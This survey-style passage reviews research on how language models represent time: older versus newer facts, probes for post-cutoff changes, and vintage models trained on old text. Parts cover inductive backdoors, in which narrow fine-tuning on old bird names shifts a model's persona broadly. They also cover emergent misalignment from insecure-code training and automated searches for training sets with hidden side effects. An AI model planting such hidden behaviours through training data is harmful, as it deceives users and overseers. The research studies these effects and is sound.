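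Only six records were in conflict for all four models. Mistral and Llama 3.1 shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models, which have a common design and training data, shared 38. The Qwen models had far fewer conflicts overall, and given how many each model had, both pairs overlapped about five times as much as they would by chance. The comparison therefore doesn't favour either similar design or training text of similar recency as the explanation, although Hossain and colleagues suggest that recency matters more.

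### Changing the answer from inside the model

Hossain and colleagues tried several ways to switch a model from the older name to the newer one. The table gives the share of conflicts in which each method worked.

| | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Mistral, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records that pass the filter | 28.2% | 39.8% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Conflicts among them | 4.1% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
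| Date prefix | 61.4% | 78.2% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Instruction to give the current fact | 41.6% | 27.8% | 15.4% | 19.3% |
| Patch at the best layer | 72.3% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 81.6% |
| Edit along the date direction | 51.5% | 61.7% | 29.3% | 38.2% |
| Edit along a random direction | 25.7% | 17.7% | 24.1% | 31.2% |

The date prefix puts a phrase such as "In 2023:" before the plain question. Hossain and colleagues selected only cases where a very similar dated prompt had worked, so the prefix's success isn't independent evidence that the newer name is in the model. The figures do show that the effect usually survives a change of wording, but not in a fifth to two-fifths of cases.

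The instruction "Answer with the current, most up-to-date fact" worked much less often than the prefix, although the correct answer to both prompts is the same name. In the three larger models, the instruction failed in more than two-thirds of conflicts. One explanation is that the model associates Scholz with 2022 and 2023 but does not firmly associate those years with the word "current". That would fit the evidence in the previous section that models have no single representation of the present.

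In an activation patching experiment, Hossain and colleagues ran the dated question about Germany, copied the activations at its last token in one layer, and put them into the run on the plain question. At the best layer, this changed the answer in 72% to 85% of conflicts. They conclude that the upper layers hold the preference for the older answer. In Llama 3.1, however, the best layer was the last of 32. The model predicts the next token using only the last token's activations from that layer, so the patch is almost guaranteed to transfer the start of the answer.

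The earliest layer at which a patch has nearly its full effect is more informative. This layer was a little over halfway through the network in Mistral and about three-quarters of the way through in the other models. By that point, the date has evidently influenced the last token. This agrees with Niwa and colleagues' finding that upper layers turn the year into a preference for one name.

The edit tests whether the date has a common effect across offices. If *h*(*q*) is the list of activations for the plain prompt at the chosen layer, and *h*(*q*′) is the list for the dated one, the direction is the average difference between them:

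Δ = mean[*h*(*q*′) − *h*(*q*)]

The edited run replaces *h*(*q*) with *h*(*q*) + αΔ, where α sets the strength of the edit. For the German question, Δ would be an average over many heads of government, so it would contain almost no information about Scholz. If adding it changes the answer from Merkel to Scholz, the name must already be stored in the model, and Δ only makes the model favor it over Merkel's.

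The edit reversed 29% to 62% of conflicts, against 18% to 31% for a random direction of the same length. The difference is large for the Qwen models but only about five percentage points for Mistral. Since even a random direction reversed up to 31% of conflicts, the two answers must have been nearly tied in many of them.

A stricter test computed Δ from some offices and applied it to others. Adding Δ moved 32% to 54% of the conflicts to the newer name, but it also changed 15% to 21% of answers about offices that had no conflict. The direction worked at least as well when Hossain and colleagues added it near the start of the network, where patching did almost nothing. They therefore claim only that the direction matters, not that the preference is located in one layer. A direction computed without dated prompts did about equally well. It came from the difference between offices where a model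 favoured the newer name and offices where it favoured the older one.

All these figures come from cases that the researchers had already identified as conflicts. When they trained a linear probe to recognise conflicts from the plain question alone, its AUC was between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. The results also compare only two supplied names. When the models wrote freely, they often continued with a definition or other text that wasn't a name, and none of the interventions reliably produced the newer holder's name.

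Still, in at least some cases, the old fact remains available after a model learns the new one, and a date can determine which one the model gives. The experiments make it hard to argue that new facts simply overwrite old ones.

### A probe for changes after the cutoff

In Hossain and colleagues' conflicts, the training text included the newer fact. In *The Geometry of Forgetting* (May 2026), Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues made the more surprising claim that a linear probe on a model's activations can detect which of its facts have changed since its training cutoff, with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.95.

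Elbadry and colleagues wrote 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners, each naming a year from 2010 to 2026. They asked six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters these questions and read the activations at the first word of each answer. A question counts as changed if the correct holder for its year took over after the model's cutoff. For example, Llama 2, whose cutoff was September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, but Josh Shapiro had replaced him in January 2023.

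This definition creates what Elbadry and colleagues call the calendar-token confound. A question about 2014 can never count as changed for Llama 2, while one about 2025 often does, so a probe could score well just by detecting a late year in the question. To reduce this confound, they trained and tested the probe only on questions about years after the model's cutoff, and kept all questions about the same office on one side of the train-test split.

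| Model | Training cutoff | AUC, all years | AUC, later years only | Wrong answers on changed facts that match no recorded holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | September 2022 | 0.975 | 0.951 | 71% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | September 2023 | 0.973 | 0.929 | 79% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | December 2023 | 0.959 | 0.932 | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.854 | 86% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.825 | 52% |
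| Gemma 2, 2 billion | June 2024 | 0.942 | 0.844 | 73% |

They also checked whether the probe was reacting only to the name of a former holder. Models sometimes give such a name even when the answer hasn't changed since their cutoff. For example, Llama 2 said that Toshiba owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, when Sharp already owned it. For all six models, the probe on average placed these answers on the unchanged side, and placed former holders' names on the changed side when the correct answer had changed since the cutoff.

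### Why CCS and measures of uncertainty missed the changes

Contrast-consistent search, the label-free method described earlier, averaged an AUC of 0.54 on the same task. Measures of uncertainty, such as how widely a model spreads its probability or how much its answers vary between samples, averaged no higher than 0.57. Elbadry and colleagues argue that such methods cannot succeed, because the probe's direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions for correctness and uncertainty. But in a space of several thousand dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The angle shows that the probe measures something other than correctness or uncertainty, but not what it measures.

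For CCS there is a simpler explanation. CCS looks for a direction that separates what a model represents as true from what it represents as false. Training text that stops in September 2022 supports the statement "Wolf is governor of Pennsylvania", so a model trained on it can reasonably represent the statement as true, and CCS would label it true even if the method worked perfectly. Failing to flag the statement as outdated therefore doesn't count against CCS as a way of finding what a model represents as true.

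Uncertainty is somewhat related to whether an answer is outdated. The models' probabilities were most concentrated for correct answers (average entropy 1.12), less for former holders (1.99), and least for names that match nobody in the record (2.93). Uncertainty probably fails on the whole set because the unchanged questions include many wrong answers too. The models also gave about 31% of the former holders' names with more confidence than the median correct answer.

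### How a model could have a signal about events it never read about

A model can contain information about an event after its stated cutoff only if earlier text made the event predictable or the stated cutoff is wrong. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that models frequently have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training, so a model may have read about some changes that happened after its stated cutoff. This could explain part of the signal for changes just after the cutoff, but is unlikely to explain the signal for changes two or three years later.

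Many changes of office are predictable, though. Pennsylvania's constitution barred Wolf from a third consecutive term, and by September 2022 the campaign to succeed him was well under way, so readers could expect a new governor in January before the election took place. Models can also learn that some kinds of office change hands more often than others, as the dated model of Dhingra and colleagues did.

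To estimate how well a probe could do by detecting only the kind of office and the year, suppose half the questions are about coaches, who have a 50% chance of leaving each year, and half are about heads of government, who have a 15% chance. The questions are spread evenly over one, two, three and four years after the cutoff. The chance that the office has changed hands after *k* years is 1 − 0.5ᵏ for a coach and 1 − 0.85ᵏ for a head of government, so it ranges from 15% for a head of government after one year to 94% for a coach after four. Ranking the questions by these chances would give the probe an AUC of 0.80, just below the lowest score among the six models, 0.83.

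Restricting the questions to later years doesn't remove this clue, since an office is more likely to have changed hands by 2026 than by 2023. The AUC is also lower when the restricted questions cover fewer calendar years, as expected if the probe uses this clue. It is 0.95 for Llama 2, where they cover four years, 0.93 for the two models with cutoffs in 2023, where they cover three, and 0.83 to 0.85 for the three models with cutoffs in June 2024, where they cover two. This pattern is suggestive at most, because later cutoffs also leave fewer examples to train the probe on, which could produce the same decline.

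The age of the stored answer is another possible clue. When asked who would coach Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, who had left well before the model's cutoff. An answer that old could indicate that the training data contained little recent text about the office, or that the office changes holders often. But the answer's age can't be the main source of the signal. Most of the wrong answers on changed facts matched no recorded holder (see the last column of the table), and a model with no correct holder stored for an office can't track whether that holder has left. Since the probe did well on sets made up largely of such cases, it probably relies more on the office and the year than on the stored fact.

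### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Elbadry and colleagues tried to rule out explanations of this kind by giving identical questions to pairs of models. They chose offices that changed hands between the two models' cutoffs. Shapiro's succession, for example, falls between the cutoffs of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. They argue that if the probe detects only something in the question, it should respond alike in both models. Across twelve pairs, the probe on the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of cases.

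Both models get the same questions, but each has its own probe, trained on labels that depend on that model's cutoff. A probe that had learned to give high scores to years after September 2022 would score a question about 2023 high, and one that had learned to do so for years after June 2024 would score it low. Neither would need any information about Pennsylvania. Price and colleagues found earlier that activations distinguish headlines from before and after a model's cutoff, which makes such a signal quite likely. The two probes' scales were also fitted separately, so one probe could give higher scores on every question.

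It is also odd that the comparison between models succeeds almost every time, when the probes are clearly less accurate at telling changed from unchanged offices within a single model. An easier clue in the comparison would explain this difference. A fairer comparison would add questions about the same years and similar offices whose holders did not change between the two cutoffs. If the model with the earlier cutoff also scored higher on those questions, the year alone would be enough to explain the result.

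By contrast, the probe that Hossain and colleagues used did little better than chance. It had to recognise a conflict between two names that the model had learned, from a question that mentioned no year. It would be strange if activations revealed changes that a model never read about more clearly than contradictions in what it did read. The two studies used different tasks and models, but an obvious possible explanation for the gap is that only the other study's questions mentioned a year.

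The probe's direction also has little effect on what the models answer. When Elbadry and colleagues removed a closely related direction from the models' activations, none of 300 answers changed in Llama 2, and fewer than 10% changed in Mistral and Llama 3.1. Adding the direction at high strength made the model's own answer less likely, often even when that answer was correct or invented. They conclude that the direction reflects competition between possible office-holders more than whether an answer is outdated, which is a weaker claim than that a model represents which of its facts are outdated.

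A better test would compare the probe's forecasts with those of a simple statistical model. Researchers could give the statistical model the history of each office up to the cutoff, along with any fixed terms and scheduled elections, and check whether the activations predict changes more accurately. People in 2022 also had expectations about who would leave office, so a probe that only matched those expectations would be evidence about *b*(*t*), the beliefs of the time. Its predictions would have to be more accurate than theirs to suggest that the language model had learned something about the world that contemporary authors had missed.

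### Why the results do not extend to superseded beliefs

A language model can store both Merkel and Scholz as German chancellor because each name is correct for some years, and authors in those years used it. Finding both names, or a direction that shifts the balance between them, therefore fits either a dated-belief model or a time-indexed world model. The other results on office-holders also fit either one.

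Parametric temporal conflict is defined as requiring an older answer that was once correct and a date on which a newer one replaced it. The definition would have to change to cover the claim that light travels through an ether. That claim was never true, so there is no date of change to look up in Wikidata.

Researchers could still adapt the method by keeping the year fixed and varying the question, with pairs such as "In 1880, did physicists think that light travels through an ether?" and "In 1880, did light travel through an ether?" They could then apply the filter, the patching and the edit to the difference between the two prompts. If a direction computed from the ether and similar cases also separated belief from fact for other abandoned theories, it might represent the distinction between *b*(*t*) and *w*(*t*), or only the difference between what authors wrote in 1880 and what historians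 later wrote about 1880. Elbadry and colleagues expect that changes in scientific consensus will need new evaluation methods, because their approach requires an unambiguous holder for every date.

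## Old bird names that make a model answer as if it were the nineteenth century

In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model only on outdated bird names. This changed its answers on many subjects at once, whereas the experiments on office-holders changed the answer about one office at a time.

### The training set and the answers

The training set has 208 short exchanges in which a user asks for the name of a bird species and the assistant gives a name that was common in the nineteenth century but is no longer used. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), which reused the data, traces the names to John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). One of them is "Swallow-tailed Hawk", now called the swallow-tailed kite. The exchanges are only about birds and contain no dates.

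Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on this set for three passes, or 624 exchanges in total, and then asked it about other topics. It gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

In a companion experiment, they fine-tuned the model to use the German names of cities that used to be in Germany and are now in Poland or Czechia. The model then behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. The names only partly determine that period. Nearly all the Czech cities belonged to Germany only from 1938 to 1945, but most of the Polish ones were German long before 1900, and many Germans still use the old names today. Part of the reason for the result may be that people have written so much about those decades.

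### Repetitions with other models and other data

When Betley and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on open models, whose parameters anyone can download, the effect appeared again but was much weaker than in GPT-4.1. Clarke and colleagues also found a much weaker effect in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They asked each fine-tuned model ten general questions and had another language model judge whether the answers showed a nineteenth-century persona. After training on 600 exchanges with old bird names, at most 10% of the answers did.

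They also trained models on 5,000 exchanges, some models with only old names and others with only names from Audubon's book that are still in use, such as "Sharp-shinned Hawk". In both cases, the average rate of nineteenth-century answers was at most 4.9%. Any such answers from the models trained on current names must have a cause other than outdated names, perhaps an error by the judge.

The small models could still adopt the persona. When the training data also included 20,000 exchanges in which other users received current names, the persona appeared in 72% of Qwen's answers and 77% of Gemma's to the user who had received the old names. In a smaller mixture, the persona was more common when the current names were for the same birds as the old ones (60% for Qwen and 74% for Gemma) than when they were other names from Audubon's book (40% and 32%). Since the birds were the same, this suggests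 the models were responding to the age of the names.

It is less clear how coherent the persona was. Two people read the same 40 answers. One found a coherent nineteenth-century persona in 19 of them, and the other, who applied a stricter standard, found one in 11. Many of the other answers contained archaic or historical fragments that didn't form a consistent character.

Many other training sets have this effect too. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find training sets that change a model's behaviour in ways a reader of the data wouldn't expect. One of their eight target behaviours was answering as if living in the nineteenth century, which they tested with questions such as "what year is it?" Each set had about 150 exchanges, and the search measured its effect on a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion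 parameters. The search produced more than 500 working sets for every behaviour. Of the nineteenth-century sets, 85% also had a statistically significant effect on all five other models tested, which had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, compared with an average of 72% across all eight behaviours.

These sets came from a search for this effect, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary training data would produce it. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained a model on the same set again. But if the original result were an accident of Audubon's vocabulary, it would be hard to explain why so many different sets work, and on several models.

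### Why a model might change its period instead of its bird names

Betley and colleagues explain the result by treating fine-tuning as a rough form of Bayesian inference. Let *D* be the training set and *H* a hypothesis about how the assistant behaves. Then

P(*H* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *H*) · P(*H*)

where P(*D* | *H*) is the probability that such an assistant would give the answers in *D*, and P(*H*) is how readily training arrives at that behaviour in the first place. They compare an ordinary modern assistant, an assistant with a nineteenth-century persona on every subject, and one that has this persona only when someone asks for a bird.

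A few exchanges are enough to rule out the modern assistant. Suppose it would give an obsolete name 1% of the time, and a nineteenth-century speaker would do so half the time. Each exchange then favours the nineteenth-century speaker by a factor of 50, or 5.6 bits, for a total of more than 1,100 bits over the whole set. But the assistant that changes only for birds fits the data exactly as well as the one that changes for everything, so the choice between them depends entirely on the prior, P(*H*).

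Betley and colleagues give two reasons why the general persona might have the advantage. The original training text contains many nineteenth-century speakers, real and fictional, but presumably none who sound nineteenth-century only when discussing birds. The fine-tuning was also very light. It used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so the model had to rely mostly on representations it already had. If one of these represents the period, shifting it makes most of the old names more likely at once, whereas learning them separately takes many small changes. Shifting it also changes other answers that depend on the period, such as the number of states.

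Betley and colleagues point to earlier work by Turner and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on malicious medical advice. A model that gave bad advice only on medicine needed larger parameter changes to fit the training data equally well than one that had become malicious in general. One could make the same measurement for bird names. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is post hoc and that they can't predict which other datasets will have such broad effects.

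The small models don't fit this account well. If a general persona is always simpler than one restricted to birds, 5,000 exchanges with old names should have produced it easily. Clarke and colleagues suggest that when old names appear only in answers to requests for a bird, training tends to associate the names with the request. If so, the narrow behaviour was easier for Qwen and Gemma to learn. Simplicity therefore can't explain why a model learns one behaviour rather than the other unless we can measure which is simpler for that model.

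A reader commenting on Betley and colleagues' announcement proposed mixing ordinary modern answers into the bird data. On the Bayesian account, this should suppress the general persona, because an assistant from the nineteenth century would be unlikely to give those answers, while an assistant that adopts the persona only for birds could. Clarke and colleagues ran roughly this experiment, and the persona almost disappeared, with at most one positive answer in 200 for Qwen. However, their models had shown little of the persona even after training on old names alone, so there wasn't much to suppress.

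### Is there a single variable for the period?

The best evidence that fine-tuning can work by shifting one internal variable comes from other tasks. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on tasks that reveal a fact only indirectly. In one, the model learned the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, and could then name the city and answer questions about it. In another, it learned to choose the riskier of two options, and could then describe itself as risk-seeking.

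Wang and colleagues restricted the training to a single layer and found that what it added to the activations was nearly parallel at almost every token they checked, even in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. In effect, the model had learned to add a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts its activations in the same direction whatever the text. Training only such a vector, with the rest of the model unchanged, often worked as well as ordinary fine-tuning. If training on the old bird names adds a similar vector for "nineteenth century", that would explain why it also affects an answer about states.

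But none of these tasks involved a historical period. Wang and colleagues also repeated the training from different random starting points and got vectors that pointed in quite different directions. These vectors had little in common with the obvious candidate, the difference between the activations for "London" and "City 12345". So adding one vector can be enough to change many answers, even if there is no particular variable that training always finds.

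Research on emergent misalignment gives mixed support too. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies one feature of the activations, a "toxic persona", that is especially effective at producing the behaviour when strengthened and at reducing it when weakened. In another of their experiments, Betley and colleagues trained a model to name only Israeli dishes and found that features related to Israel in general increased, while those for Israeli food did not. That fits a broad shift, but they add that several disparate features seemed to contribute.

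*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) offers an explanation that may not need a special variable. It measures how far each test question lies from the training questions in the original model's activations. Misbehaviour spread less to questions that were further away, with an average correlation of −0.73 over twelve settings. If bird names work the same way, training a model on them should change its answers about hunting or botany more than its answers about taxation. A single variable that affected every subject equally would not produce that difference.

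Research on which year a model takes as the present gives another reason for doubt. In the small models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested, fine-tuning on shifted dates changed the year the model stated but usually not the year implied by its verb tenses. The same tense test would be easy to run on a model trained on the old bird names. If the model began to continue "In 1950 there" with "will", the training would have changed something that affects both its grammar and its factual answers. If it still wrote "was", "the period" would be a name for several things that can change separately.

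### A date, a book or a costume

The model might have learned to imitate Audubon's book, or old books in general, without representing any period. Its answer of 38 states counts against imitation of that particular book, because the United States had 26 states in 1838 and didn't reach 38 until 1876. By then the telegraph, which the model named as a recent invention, was more than thirty years old, and the telephone would have been a better choice. The two answers suggest a loose idea of "the nineteenth century" more than any single year. Betley and colleagues allow for this, saying that the persona needn't be one coherent character and may be a set of behaviours with only the period in common.

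The training set may encourage a caricature of a nineteenth-century speaker. A real American of 1838 would often have used bird names that are still current, but the set leaves those names out. If half of that person's answers would have been current names, a speaker who gives *only* obsolete names fits the data better than the real person by 1 bit per exchange, or 208 bits in all. Such a speaker resembles a modern author writing deliberately old-fashioned dialogue, and the original training text includes plenty of historical fiction. A caricature would also explain the archaic fragments that Clarke and colleagues' readers found.

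Style alone can't explain all of the model's answers, because a model could write in Victorian prose and still say there are 50 US states. Some factual associations must have changed too. Separating them from style may be difficult, since An and colleagues found that current models' representation of when a text was written is closely tied to its wording. One could fine-tune one model on outdated facts in modern prose and another on timeless facts in old prose, then ask both how many states there are.

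### Facts of the period and beliefs of the period

The 38 states and the recent telegraph are facts that have since changed, so they fit both hypotheses, as the results on office-holders do. The bird names are similar, since "Swallow-tailed Hawk" was once a good name.

An answer that light travels through an ether would express a superseded belief. A model with a nineteenth-century persona may also express moral and political opinions of the time, for example on whether women should vote. These opinions are neither changed facts nor superseded beliefs in the sense used here, and the state of the world at a given date doesn't settle them. Clarke and colleagues and Ye and colleagues count all such answers together in their persona rates, so the rates can't show whether facts, beliefs and opinions change together.

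If the bird names also made a model affirm the ether, even though the training data contained no scientific errors, the result would not favour dated beliefs. Both hypotheses predict that answer from a model with a Victorian persona, as they do with a prompt dated 1880. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses probes to investigate a separate question, whether such a persona changes what the model represents as true.

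The opposite result would be more informative. Suppose the fine-tuned model counted 38 states and considered the telegraph new, but denied that there was an ether. It would be describing the world as it was around 1880 rather than repeating what people believed then. A dated-belief model could do this only by drawing on later knowledge about the ether. But the shift could also be incomplete, with the model keeping modern answers where modern text states them most emphatically. Researchers would therefore need to match questions about changed facts and superseded beliefs on how often old and new text give each answer. If answers about changed facts still shifted more, frequency alone would not explain the gap.

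## Models trained only on old text

If a model trained on modern text denied the ether while playing a Victorian persona, it might only be drawing on modern physics. A vintage language model has no modern physics to draw on. If it gave the truth a higher probability than writers in its period did, it would have had to find something in the old text that they had missed, and the dated-belief hypothesis gives no reason to expect that.

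Modern models can't substitute for vintage ones, because they recognise the famous cases. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a modern model with 20 billion parameters on pairs of rival explanations, such as relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether. The model had to pick the explanation that reinterpreted the accepted account. It chose correctly in 87% of trials when the descriptions used familiar names, but in only 48% when they used meaningless substitutes. Its accuracy on relativity was 100% either way, because the algebra alone is enough to identify the theory.

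### The proposal and its uses

In *Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk he published as a transcript, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposed training models on text, and possibly images, up to a chosen date, such as 2019, 1900 or even AD 200.

One use is to test forecasting methods on the past. A model with a 2019 cutoff could forecast the next five years, including the course of the pandemic once the first reports came in. Another use is to see whether a model can reinvent ideas that turned out to be good, such as the web or quantum computing for a model with a 1989 cutoff, or Newton's laws for one with a 1600 cutoff. Evans also suggests measuring a work's originality by a model's log loss, for example by testing how unexpected the text of special relativity is to a model trained on everything before it. Historians could talk with a simulated person from 1700, or combine Chinese and Western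 texts that no single library held at the time.

His last use bears most directly on the two hypotheses. Evans points out that training a base model only teaches it to imitate text, and that a system meant to improve people's beliefs needs examples of good predictions and good ideas, which history can supply. Researchers could, for instance, take a model with an 1850 cutoff, train it further to identify which disputed claims of 1850 later proved true, and then test whether what it learned carries over to the disputes of 1900. Success would show that old text contains usable clues to the truth, but not that imitation alone had led the model to use them.

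Evans also considers a cheaper alternative, which is to train a model on text from all periods and label every document with its date, much as Dhingra and colleagues did with date prefixes. He doesn't count this as a true vintage model, because later knowledge could still affect its answers for an earlier date.

### talkie-1930

The model talkie-1930, with 13 billion parameters, was the largest vintage model its makers knew of when they released it. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They set the cutoff at the end of 1930 because the American public domain extended only that far.

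Filtering by the date on a library record lets some later text through, because some records have the wrong date and some old books come with a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to detect short word sequences that would be out of place before 1931, and used it to filter whole documents.

The filter missed some later text. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws with their dates. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks are easy to spot because the dates of the events are well known. A leaked footnote on the physics of 1950 would be much harder to notice, and could distort a test on the ether more.

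Turning talkie into a chatbot also introduced modern influence. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on questions and answers extracted from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old reference works. They then trained it on its own answers to a range of requests, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging which answers were better, and finally on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this training shapes the model's behaviour in anachronistic ways. After such training, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in the numbered lists typical of modern chatbots.

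The chatbot's fluent answers can also be made up. In *Introducing talkie*, a note on his weblog, Willison (2026) asked it to generate an SVG (a modern image format) of a pelican riding a bicycle. It replied that someone had generated one in 1860, and added that pelicans sometimes fish on horseback along the Rhine. If a vintage chatbot produces a sentence that resembles a later discovery, researchers need to know how many wrong sentences it produces with the same confidence. The base model's probabilities are better evidence, since no modern judge has affected them.

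### Earlier cutoffs: TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's libraries. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, and built a new tokeniser from the old text because an existing one would contain modern vocabulary.

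They were also stricter than the talkie team when training the model to answer questions. Every answer could use only words from a passage in an old document and a short list of function words, and a program discarded any answer that broke this rule. They still used Claude Opus to write the first 1,000 questions to fit the answers, and a modern language model to judge the quality of the larger set.

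Later text still got in, and Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to the way libraries date journals and other series, where the main date can be the year the series began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so a volume that describes the Czechoslovak republic of 1918 passed as older than 1913. The journal of the US House of Representatives began in 1789, and an earlier version of the model learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 from it.

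In a systematic search for leaks of later text, several vintage chatbots were asked about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines. A model passed on an event only if it gave the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. TypewriterLM passed on 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it (one of 1,168). If it had known the later events as well as the earlier ones, it would have passed on about 72 of them, so most of the later record is clearly missing from its training text. But because the model recalls so few of the events it should have learned about, it would usually also fail to recall a fact that had leaked in through a single volume.

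The chat version of talkie scored 34.5% on events before its cutoff, compared with 2.9% for the base version. It scored 0.0% on events after the cutoff. The gain could have come from learning how to answer questions, or partly from facts in its conversations with Claude. Under a looser standard that didn't require the year, the chat version gave some information about 0.9% of later events, compared with 0.3% for the base version.

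Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich, is a family of models with 4 billion parameters, trained on 80 billion tokens of text. A daily.dev summary of the project lists the cutoffs as 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, the economic historians behind the project, explain why they didn't prompt a modern model to speak from the past. They argue that neither a modern historian nor a modern model can discuss the Munich Agreement of 1938 without knowledge of the war that followed, and that no prompt fully removes that hindsight. They named the models after Leopold von Ranke, who wanted to show the past as it actually was. Their own claim is more modest and closer to *b*(*t*). They say that such models reproduce the beliefs and uncertainties of a period more reliably.

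### Surprise before and after the cutoff

If a vintage model has no later text, descriptions of later events should have a higher log loss. Levine and colleagues call this surprise and measure it in bits per byte. For a text of *B* bytes made of tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on,

bits per byte = −(1/*B*) Σᵢ log₂ P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

In English, one letter takes up one byte. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes models comparable even when their tokenisers split the text differently.

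Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* and averaged the results by decade. Surprise rose after the model's 1930 cutoff, most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The rise may have been slower at first because the world of 1935 resembled that of 1930 more than the world of 1965 did, but leaked text about Roosevelt and the war would also have kept surprise low for the 1930s and 1940s.

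Luo and colleagues repeated the measurement on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. They gave each model a description of an event followed by the year, and compared events before the model's cutoff with events after it.

| Base model, except Llama | Cutoff | Bits per byte before | Bits per byte after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM, 1.2 billion | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| GPT-1900, 3.29 billion | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
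| TypewriterLM, 7.24 billion | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| talkie-1930, 13 billion | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 (chat version), 8 billion | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

For a description 60 bytes long, TypewriterLM's average is about 74 bits before 1913 and 96 bits after.

Llama 3.1, a modern model, has the highest ratio in the table. This is consistent with the rest of the comparison, because Luo and colleagues calculated the ratio at Llama's own cutoff in 2023, so it too compares events that the training text could have covered with events that it couldn't. The ratio is imprecise, because only 38 events in the set are later than 2023. When the researchers plotted Llama's surprise by decade, the curve stayed flat through 1913 and 1930 and fell slightly towards the present. The flat curve is a useful control because it shows that descriptions of twentieth-century events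 aren't harder to predict in general.

The ratio doesn't measure how clean a model's training text is. TimeCapsuleLLM has the lowest ratio mainly because it predicts everything badly. It predicts descriptions of events before 1875 worse than talkie predicts descriptions of events after 1930. The year at the end of each description must also account for some of the increase, since "1969" is rare in text from before 1913.

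New words also raise a model's surprise, regardless of the event described. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained models of up to 349 million parameters on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and compared old and new words in matched sentences. For his largest model, surprise was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words from after 1918 than on words from the period. Two modern Polish models didn't show this gap. One unfamiliar noun can therefore raise a vintage model's surprise at a sentence about a later event, even if people at the time had long expected the event.

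### What the surprise measures

The most careful work on this measure is *Lüshi-1840*, in which Liu (2026) wanted a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff. The available collections of old Chinese books have no publication dates, so he first dated each book by the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines. Under this rule, the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, was read as the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting text effectively stopped at 1644 but also contained twentieth-century material. When Liu gave the model the names of the Qing emperors' reigns up to the one current in 1840, the character it ranked first was the start of the next reign's name.

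For his second attempt, Liu used a modern language model to sort 9,643 books by date of composition, and rules to remove paragraphs containing names that revealed a later date. He then searched for other signs of later text and found at least four whole books that were probably written too late to include, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

Liu tested the new model, which has just under a billion parameters, on a history that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927. It tells the events of 1645 to 1911 year by year, so its style changes little at 1840. He also divided by the surprise of a modern model, to allow for passages that are hard for any model to predict. If *h*_M(*S*) is the average number of bits per character that model M needs for the passages *S*, and R is the modern reference, the relative surprise is

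*r*(*S*) = *h*_M(*S*) / *h*_R(*S*)

The value was 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for events after 1840, a ratio of 1.38. When each of four other modern models replaced the vintage one, the ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01.

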